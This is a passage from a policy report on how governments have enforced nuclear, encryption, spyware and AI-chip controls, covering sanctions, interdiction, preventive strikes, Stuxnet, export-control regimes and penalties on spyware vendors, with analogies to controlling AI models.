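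The sanctions remain in force, because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. But no UN body now investigates breaches as the panel did. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work. It can publish evidence and help its members choose targets for their own sanctions, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Its first report, in May 2025, covered the illegal arms trade between North Korea and Russia. Its second estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025.

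Sanctions on North Korea weakened for two reasons. Russia, which had voted for the sanctions, supplied some of what other countries withheld. North Korea also stole money by hacking, and customs officers could not intercept that income.

### The Khan network and interdiction at sea

Pakistan acquired the bomb from outside the NPT, and its leading centrifuge expert, Abdul Qadeer Khan, sold centrifuge technology to other countries. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, which used them to make bomb material. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings for a bomb, apparently of Chinese origin.

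Khan's network spread its work across countries whose governments had not approved it. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, a trading company in Dubai handled orders, and engineers in Switzerland and other countries supplied expertise. The factory's owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Much of the equipment had ordinary industrial uses, so export inspectors had little reason to stop any one shipment. How much the Pakistani government knew is still disputed. In 2004 it pardoned Khan, put him under house arrest and refused to let foreign investigators question him. The United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and did not press hard for more.

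The law of the sea limited how far countries could get around uncooperative governments by stopping shipments at sea. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the *So San*, a freighter flying no flag in the Arabian Sea, and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen then said it had bought them. The marines could lawfully board a ship without a nationality, but no rule forbade Yemen to buy missiles from North Korea. The United States also wanted Yemen's help against al-Qaeda, so it let the ship go within days.

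President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative about six months later. Governments that endorse it promise to share intelligence, train together and use their existing powers to stop shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, but China has not. The initiative creates no new right to stop ships on the high seas, and it would not have made the *So San*'s cargo unlawful. The United States has also made agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, whose flags many merchant ships fly, to get permission to board their ships more quickly.

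The best-known seizure followed in October 2003. American and British intelligence services, which had penetrated Khan's network, learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The German government asked the owner to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, so nobody had to board it by force, and officials there removed the containers they were looking for. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

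American officials presented the seizure as a success for the new initiative, although a former non-proliferation official later said it was a separate operation. The seizure alone also can't explain Libya's decision. Libya had already opened talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003 because it wanted an end to sanctions, and the invasion of Iraq began that month. The seizure probably strengthened the Western position, because Libya could no longer deny that it was buying centrifuges.

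Even this operation missed one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. The searchers learned of it from Libya. By then Khan's partners had been selling for more than 15 years, and Iran already had what it needed to build its own centrifuges. A buyer that has learned to make the parts no longer depends on shipments that can be intercepted.

### Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq or provoke it?

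On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium, although Iraq belonged to the NPT and inspectors had been visiting the site. Iraq had no bomb when the United States and its allies attacked it in 1991, and for many years people cited the raid as proof that a well-aimed strike could stop a country from getting nuclear weapons.

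In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor substantially delayed Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon, that inspectors or French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt, and that the attack may have made Saddam Hussein more determined.

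Later evidence from Iraqi sources led to a more mixed conclusion. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Iraq chose to enrich uranium, partly with huge electromagnets of a type the United States had used during the Second World War. The programme was grossly inefficient, but after ten years Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

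The raid therefore strengthened Iraq's intention to build a bomb while reducing its means of doing so. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done without it. The raid delayed him by years if he was going to seek a weapon anyway, but if he was undecided, it helped persuade him to seek one and moved the work to places that no inspector visited. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on these findings, warns that forcing a programme underground can also give the attacker a false sense of security.

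The 1991 war supports that warning. When the air campaign began, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors who entered Iraq afterwards found more than 20 involved in the weapons programme. Bombing damaged some of them, but the inspectors ended the programme by finding and destroying what was left. They could do this because Iraq's defeat gave them the right to search the whole country.

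Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots who bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and later head of Israeli military intelligence, claims that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its nuclear programme after an Israeli strike. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this. The claim is hard to reconcile with what Iraq did in the 1980s but fits Syria better. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and no public evidence shows that Syria built another. Syria had a single plant that it could not easily replace, and civil war broke out less than four years later.

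These strikes are among the few that governments have launched in peacetime. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a country targeted nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars already under way, including Allied attacks on German-controlled heavy water in Norway and Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station in the 1980s.

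Researchers can't measure the effect of bombing simply by comparing nuclear programmes that were bombed with those that weren't. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states attacked when they believed the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did little to deter them. The bombed programmes therefore tend to belong to governments that already looked dangerous to their enemies and may have been unusually determined from the start.

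In *Attacking the Atom*, the same two researchers, Kreps and Fuhrmann, ask whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. There are so few cases that the answer depends on judging what each country would have done if its facilities had not been bombed. Careful researchers and practitioners can disagree widely about that, as the Osirak dispute shows.

### How long did Stuxnet delay Iran?

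Sabotage can do some of the damage of a strike without an open attack. Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It reached control systems that had no internet connection, probably on portable drives. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 after it spread to computers outside the plant.

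The Stuxnet computer worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed. The number enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010. Obama administration officials estimated that the sabotage had set Iran's nuclear programme back 18 months to two years.

Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising over the same period, because the remaining machines were working better. On that evidence, the delay may have been much shorter. Both views could be partly right, since Iran might have produced even more without the worm. Iranian centrifuges also often broke down for ordinary reasons, so it is hard to say how many failures Stuxnet caused.

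The worm also depended on secrecy. Once it was discovered, Iran could clean its computers and look for similar attacks, so the attackers could not expect the same method to work again. By 2013, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

The 2015 nuclear agreement gained time by giving Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear program. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, cut its operating centrifuges to about 5,000 and accepted closer inspections. American officials estimated that the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb grew from two or three months to about a year. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

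### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes most of Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. The possible exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

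Estimates of the delay varied from the beginning. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. The Pentagon soon after said one to two years. Both estimates depended on whether Iran could recover its enriched uranium and whether it had centrifuges hidden elsewhere, which nobody outside Iran could check.

The largest unknown is Iran's enriched uranium, because the IAEA can't say how much survives or where it is. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports the agency's last estimate, which was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent on the day the bombing began. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms at that level is enough for one bomb if Iran enriches it further. The stockpile would therefore be enough for about ten bombs, the same figure that Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike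 campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) attributes to experts.

A second and much larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Preventing an Iranian bomb was one of several aims that Trump announced, according to Sullivan's (2026) *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* Nuclear facilities were again among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The United States and Iran signed a preliminary peace deal in June, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. By November the Pentagon estimated that the war had cost it $48.3 billion, though only part of that can be counted as the cost of nuclear enforcement.

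The attacks have not produced an agreement on the remaining material. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts judged in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the security chief has since repeated that no deal will send the enriched uranium abroad. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, and repeated threats from Trump to strike it.

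Iran still belongs to the NPT but has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In November it told the IAEA that it could not discuss the inspectors' return while the American president was threatening more attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

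Some Iranian politicians want to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Lawmakers submitted a bill to do so in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. By mid-November members of parliament were also debating a change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The debate doesn't mean Iran has decided to do either, and threatening to leave may be a way of bargaining. But it resembles the change of intention that Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq after 1981.

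Iran has not tested a bomb, and it can almost certainly enrich far less uranium than it could in May 2025. Judged only by their effect on capacity, the strikes have worked so far. But they have also left other governments knowing much less about the programme, and Iran now has more reason to want a weapon. Iraq took ten years to get close to a bomb after the strike on Osirak, so 18 months is too short to judge the outcome in Iran.

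### Which results needed large, slow, visible facilities?

Enforcers had several advantages against nuclear programmes that they may not have when controlling other technologies. The table lists the clearest result of each measure and the conditions that made it possible.

| Measure | Clearest result | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding fuel | India ran short of uranium but kept its weapons | India needed large amounts from a few suppliers |
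| Threatening sanctions | South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes | Both depended on the United States, which found out in time |
| Seizing a shipment | Libya lost centrifuge parts | The parts had to travel by ship, and spies knew which one |
| Sabotage | Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges | Fragile machines stood together in one plant |
| Air strikes | Syria lost its reactor | Syria had one reactor and could not easily replace it |
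| Inspections after a war | Iraq's programme ended | Inspectors could search the whole country |

Strikes and sabotage worked best when the target was a single building or a roomful of machines that took years to replace, and worst against scattered sites, finished material and knowledge. Large data centres have some of the same weaknesses as an enrichment plant, since they need thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. A trained model is more like Iran's missing uranium, which fits in containers that people can move and hide, but it is harder to control because people can also copy it.

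Interdiction has the same limit. Officials could seize the centrifuge parts aboard the *BBC China*, but a developer can publish model weights without sending anything through a port.

The threat of sanctions depends less on the technology itself, because it targets a government's other interests. A country that relies on American trade or protection might stop its companies from releasing a dangerous model for the same reasons that South Korea cancelled its French plant. Miller's findings suggest that this pressure would be most effective on friendly and dependent governments and least effective on China, where the leading open-weight developers are based.

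Even so, threats needed time to work, and slow nuclear construction provided it. The United States learned of the South Korean purchase before France had delivered the plant, and of Taiwan's work before Taiwan had a weapon, so it could make demands while there was still something to stop. Governments also knew that they were starting a weapons programme and could weigh the likely penalty beforehand. Post-training an AI model takes far less time than building a reactor, and Z.ai did not foresee how fast GLM-5.3's cyber ability would grow during it. A threat cannot deter a company from developing an ability it does not foresee, but it could still affect whether the company publishes the resulting model.

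## What happened when governments tried to control the trade in hacking tools?

Hacking tools resemble offensive AI more closely than centrifuges do. They consist of code and skill, attackers and defenders use many of the same ones, and companies and brokers in dozens of countries trade in them. Governments began jointly controlling exports of these tools in 2013, about 20 years after the United States tried to stop the spread of strong encryption. Neither effort kept the software from buyers who badly wanted it. Penalties on particular foreign companies had more effect, mainly when a company needed Western money or its own government cooperated.

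### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used more than 100 idle computers to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. The American version used 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

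By then foreigners could get strong encryption without an American exporter. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, and others soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for three years for illegally exporting a munition, and dropped the case in 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters printed the source code of a new version, took the books to Europe and scanned them there. Foreign companies were also writing their own encryption products, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them from 35 countries.

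American software companies complained that they were losing sales to these competitors. In 1999 a federal appeals panel also ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech. In January 2000 the government gave way and let companies export most strong encryption after a technical review. It also let programmers publish source code online if they notified officials.

The control did have an effect while it lasted. Many people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their browser, though anyone who knew about PGP could have something much better. As in Commey's model of withheld AI, the restriction mostly delayed those who were not looking for a substitute. It also did lasting damage at home, because web software kept supporting the weak export keys for years. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use them.

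Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Encryption is particularly hard to control because a published program keeps working, whereas most hacking tools need more upkeep. An exploit stops working on devices whose owners install a fix for the flaw it uses, so spyware companies have to keep finding or buying new exploits. Governments can try to disrupt that supply even after the first sale.

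### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group that replaced CoCom, agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software". Researchers had recently found European spyware on the devices of dissidents in countries such as Bahrain and Morocco.

The members define intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by security products or to defeat a device's protections. It must also take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this definition, and so do tools that companies use to test their own networks.

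The members chose not to control intrusion software itself. If they had, someone who travelled with an infected laptop could have become an exporter. They controlled two related things:

- **Equipment and software** that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the console from which a police officer runs spyware on a suspect's phone.
- **Technology** for developing intrusion software, which means the technical knowledge needed to write it.

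The control on knowledge alarmed security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, then explains to the manufacturer how the exploit works. If the manufacturer was abroad, that explanation could count as an export. Published information was exempt, so a researcher might have needed a licence to warn a foreign manufacturer privately, but not to publish the same details.

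In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version of the control, under which exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The department would normally have refused one for products that included *zero-day* exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. Google said it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a contest in Japan that paid researchers for finding flaws in phones, and blamed the difficulty of complying with Wassenaar rules. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal.

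The United States then went back to the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The Commerce Department published a new rule on 21 October 2021, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and it took effect the following March. It lets exporters supply most customers without a licence, but they usually need one to sell to governments that the United States considers a security concern, including those of China and Russia. The United States took eight years to apply an entry it had helped to agree, although its encryption rules already covered some of the same products.

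### What membership did and did not change

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members but no inspectors or penalties. Each member government writes the arrangement's control lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. Israel, China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus are not members, though Israel says it applies the lists anyway and Cyprus has to apply the European Union's version.

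These gaps matter because of where the vendors are. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) mapped the companies, investors and individuals in the spyware trade for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and found a disproportionate number in Israel, India and Italy. India and Italy belong to Wassenaar, so membership has not driven the business away.

Members have used their powers very differently. Greece licensed the export of the spyware Predator to Madagascar in 2021, while Italy cancelled the general export licence of the Milan company Hacking Team in 2016. German prosecutors investigated the Munich company FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey without a licence and seized its accounts. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022. Italy and Germany were policing companies on their own territory. Russia is also a member and can block any change to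 the list, because decisions need every member's consent.

### American penalties on foreign vendors

The United States went beyond the arrangement and penalised companies in other countries itself.

| Date | Targets | Measure | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | NSO Group and Candiru (Israel), Positive Technologies (Russia), Computer Security Initiative Consultancy (Singapore) | Entity List | Export control regulations |
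| July 2023 | Companies in the Intellexa group | Entity List | Export control regulations |
| March 2024 | Two people and five companies linked to Intellexa | Financial sanctions | Executive Order 13694, as amended |
| April 2024 | 13 people, whom officials did not name | Visa bans | Immigration and Nationality Act |
| September 2024 | Five more people and one company linked to Intellexa | Financial sanctions | Executive Order 13694, as amended |
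| February 2026 | Operation Zero, its leader, and five associated people and companies | Financial sanctions | Executive Order 13694, as amended, and a trade-secrets law |

NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) said that NSO and another company, Candiru, had supplied spyware to foreign governments. Anyone sending either company American goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) sets a presumption that officials will refuse it.

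Intellexa is a network of companies that sells the spyware Predator. The US Treasury announced the first financial sanctions against members of the network in *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024), citing Predator's use against American officials, journalists and policy experts. The law firm Willkie explains in *OFAC targets commercial surveillance tools* (2024) that the executive order authorizing the sanctions covers cyber activity from abroad that threatens US national security, foreign policy or the economy.

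Financial sanctions reach further than the Entity List. They freeze the target's assets within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with it. The Entity List restricts exports to a company but does not by itself stop an American from buying the company's shares. In early 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, more than three years after the company was added to the Entity List. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), the second edition of the Atlantic Council's survey, calls this a "critical enforcement gap".

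The State Department announced its visa policy in February 2024. It covers people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse, and can extend to their close relatives. A visa ban takes the United States little effort or expense, and it may matter to executives who want to raise money or live there. Because the department keeps the names secret, outsiders cannot check whether those people changed their behavior.

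In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa: Sara Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz. Satter, a Reuters reporter, writes that the Treasury said each had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from the group. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, stayed on the list. Rewarding people who leave a sanctioned business could encourage others to do the same. But the government gave no evidence, and Natalia Krapiva of the campaign group Access Now objected that the public deserved to see it, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*.

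### Operation Zero and the stolen exploits

Operation Zero is a Russian *exploit broker*, a business that buys exploits from the people who write them and sells them to governments or other customers. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that Operation Zero offered rewards for exploits against American-made software. In 2023 it publicly offered up to $20 million for tools to break into phones.

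The US government sanctioned the Russian firm Operation Zero on 24 February 2026. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), Operation Zero had acquired eight hacking tools that an American company had built for the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, who had worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris, had already pleaded guilty to selling at least eight of Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker. The Treasury said Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

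The State Department also used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against stealing trade secrets, for the first time, according to Baker McKenzie. It applied the law to the broker, its leader Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury's sanctions automatically cover any company in which the targets own at least half, so Zelenyuk can't escape them by setting up a new subsidiary.

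Prosecuting Williams cut off one supplier, but sanctions provide less leverage over the broker, Operation Zero. It has said that its customers are Russian, and its own government is unlikely to stop it. The sanctions could still deter researchers elsewhere from selling to it, and banks or cryptocurrency exchanges from handling its payments. Nobody has published good evidence yet on whether they have done so.

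### What the penalties did to the companies

NSO suffered the clearest losses. Within weeks of the listing, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 NSO's chief executive stepped down and the company cut about 100 jobs, roughly one in seven. The American defence contractor L3Harris considered buying NSO's technology but gave up after the White House objected.

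The listing was only one of several setbacks for NSO. Journalists had published a large investigation into its Pegasus spyware four months earlier. WhatsApp and Apple also sued the company. In the same month as the listing, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries where its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. That restriction directly removed potential customers, and American pressure probably contributed to it. In 2025 a US jury told NSO to pay about $168 million for attacking WhatsApp's users. A judge later reduced the sum to about $4 million but barred the company from targeting WhatsApp again.

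NSO survived all this, and American investors bought control of it in October 2025. Its Pegasus spyware is still in use. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab also found that Pegasus had infected Stelios Kouloglou's phone while he sat on the European Parliament committee investigating the spyware. That committee first met after the United States blacklisted NSO.

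Similarly, Intellexa kept selling after the first sanctions in March 2024, according to the officials who imposed a second round that September. By then, researchers had found signs of new customers in countries including Angola, Madagascar and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Later research by the security company Recorded Future, summarised in The Record, which it owns, suggests that use of Intellexa's Predator spyware slowed in 2025 but continued in Iraq and probably Pakistan. A group of Predator servers linked to Mozambique was active until at least late June of that year. Recorded Future's researchers warn that part of the apparent decline may be because Intellexa is hiding its activity better, since it had changed how it named its internet domains.

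On 26 February 2026, a court in Greece, one of the countries where Intellexa worked, convicted four executives linked to the company, Dilian among them, of offences including illegal access to computer systems. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that they face up to eight years in prison. Foreign sanctions could not impose prison sentences, but Greece had jurisdiction to prosecute because the hacking happened there. Many of the victims were Greek, including the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, who had waited almost five years for a ruling.

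American penalties had the least effect on Positive Technologies, the Russian company that the United States had listed alongside NSO. Its shares began trading on the Moscow stock exchange the next month, and its sales rose sharply in 2022 as Western security companies left Russia. A protected market at home let the company manage without American customers or investors, so it is a better guide than NSO to how sanctions might affect a developer with strong state backing.

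### New names, new countries and new intermediaries

The 2025 edition of the Atlantic Council's survey covers 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries, up from 435 in 42. Graham and colleagues added 130 entries, but only 43 of those were new in 2024. The rest already existed, but the researchers had missed them or lacked the evidence to include them. The higher total therefore does not show that the trade grew by almost a third.

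More usefully, they found that vendors were still changing their names, restructuring and moving between jurisdictions, and that people who left one spyware company were still founding others. Some of this began long before the sanctions. Candiru had already used the names Grindavik Solutions, Taveta and Saito Tech by the time the United States listed it. A name change is therefore weak evidence that a penalty has hurt a company, although it does make the penalty harder to apply.

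The same problem arises with companies that carry out attacks for private clients. In September 2026 three members of the US Congress asked the Commerce Department to list the Indian companies BellTroX, CyberRoot and Sunkissed Organic Farms (formerly Appin), according to SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026). The lawmakers accuse the companies of attacking Americans for more than a decade, often to help one side in a lawsuit. Listing them would restrict their access to American software and cloud services.

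Intermediaries let a vendor reach buyers it could not deal with openly. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a later study in the Atlantic Council series, describes two main kinds, drawing on published investigations and interviews with people in the trade. Brokers usually buy and sell single components such as exploits, while resellers repackage whole products, often with training and technical support.

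Bangladesh forbids direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it obtained Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. When it bought from Intellexa in 2021, Intellexa's reseller Passitora sold the product to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands, and Toru Group dealt with Bangladesh. The Israeli vendor QuaDream set up its own reseller, InReach, in 2017 to promote its spyware outside Israel. Roberts and colleagues say that QuaDream did this to get around European export rules. In Mexico, resellers of Pegasus wrote vague contracts that hid both the product and its maker.

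These chains weaken controls because an exporter may truthfully name the next company in the chain without revealing the final customer, and a vendor can find another reseller if a government penalises the first. But intermediaries take a share of the price and need the trust of both sides, so they are not always easy to replace. Roberts and colleagues think this makes them good targets for disclosure rules, and point out that many existing policies barely mention intermediaries.

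Delivering spyware has also become a separate business. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* describes how Discover-Tech helps spyware vendors track and infect devices through targeted advertisements, without the victim clicking on anything. Citizen Lab confirmed that the technique had put Candiru's spyware on devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A penalty on a spyware developer does not automatically apply to the company that delivers its spyware.

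American investment has sometimes run counter to American policy. The number of US investors in the Atlantic Council's sample rose from 11 to 31 in a year, making the United States the largest source of investors. One of them, AE Industrial Partners, bought into the Israeli vendor Paragon in late 2024. Paragon was not on the Entity List, and American immigration officials had signed a contract with it. The Italian government later used Paragon's spyware, Graphite, on human rights defenders. An executive order of March 2023 bars US agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have misused, but it leaves officials to judge which products those are.

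Commercial vendors have become more prominent among attackers despite the penalties. In 2025, researchers attributed more zero-day exploits to them than to state-sponsored groups for the first time, according to Dark Reading. Better detection of spyware may explain some of the change, because the comparison includes only exploits that researchers caught and could attribute. Even so, it seems unlikely that sanctions on a handful of vendors had made the tools scarce. Buyers could turn to other vendors, as the earlier model of competing suppliers would predict.

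### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to bring together governments, companies and campaigners to address the trade in commercial hacking tools. According to Lawfare, its organisers hope to tame the market by changing how suppliers behave. The process does not aim to ban the tools, which many participating governments buy.

In April 2025 the process produced a code of practice for states. Supporters of the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) intend, among other things, to:

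- license exports to a specific user for a lawful purpose, taking account of the risk of repression
- consider excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts
- identify ways to impose costs on people who carry out or profit from misuse, such as prosecution, financial restrictions and travel bans
- discourage government hackers from misusing their skills after they leave.

The French Foreign Ministry announced 21 supporting governments at the Paris conference. By the end of the month there were 25, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Italy. The UK government recorded Belgium's support in October. Israel, India, Russia, China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list. Israel and India are two of the three countries where the Atlantic Council found the most vendors and related businesses.

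The code is voluntary, and many of its commitments are only to explore opportunities. It has no penalty for countries that stay out or supporters that ignore it. Governments that had faced spyware scandals at home, such as Greece, Hungary and Poland, could therefore sign without giving up much. Barrett's warning about treaties that attract members by requiring little of them applies here. Panagiotopoulos notes that the European Union still has no law specifically on the misuse of spyware, although most of the code's supporters are EU members.

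Martin (2025) reports in *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* that participants doubted whether vendors would cooperate with the process. Supporting governments have some influence because the leading spyware companies sell mainly to states. If all 26 refused to buy from any vendor that also supplied abusive customers, vendors would have to choose between the two groups. But the code only asks governments to explore such exclusions, and a vendor that already earns most of its money elsewhere would have little reason to change.

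## How far do controls on chips and rented computing reach foreign developers?

Only a handful of companies make advanced processors, so an AI developer that loses access to thousands of them has fewer alternatives than a spyware vendor, which can replace a lost reseller or exploit supplier fairly quickly. The United States has used this dependence to slow Chinese developers through export controls that their government never accepted. The developers have responded by buying the chips the rules allow, finding smugglers, renting chips in third countries and turning to Chinese processors.

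### Why governments concentrate on chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all the fast memory that sits beside them. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. This concentration gives the United States and a few friendly governments influence over most of the supply.

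Partial enforcement also achieves more with chips than with software, because developers can copy software but not chips. A government that blocks half of a shipment of processors halves the computing it would have provided. If a government deleted half the copies of a published model, developers could still get the model by copying one that remained.

Chip controls mainly affect developers. Training a leading model takes thousands of processors working together for weeks or months, but a criminal who downloads a finished model may need only one server to run it. The controls can therefore delay the next open-weight model, but they do little to stop people from using those already published.

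### From a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia

The foreign direct product rule can extend American export law to chips that never enter the United States, such as those shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that such a rule has a product scope, which defines the goods, and a second scope that depends on the destination, the use or the user.

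Suppose that a Taiwanese factory makes processors as powerful as Nvidia's H100. A Malaysian company orders 1,000 of them for a data centre in Johor, where it plans to rent them to a Chinese developer. The rules apply in this order:

1. The seller calculates the chip's *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main control starts at 4,800. It also covers chips of 1,600 or more if they pack enough performance into a small area.
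2. The seller asks whether the chip is a product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on them. Almost every factory able to make such a chip uses American tools, so the answer is nearly always yes.
3. The seller checks the destination. The rule once covered only chips going to certain groups of countries, but in January 2025 the United States extended it to all destinations, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes. American law therefore covers the shipment to Johor.
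4. The seller finds out whether this particular shipment needs a licence, since being covered by American law is not enough to require one. Since 19 November 2026 this one needs a licence for two reasons: it is going to Malaysia, and a Chinese company will use the computing.
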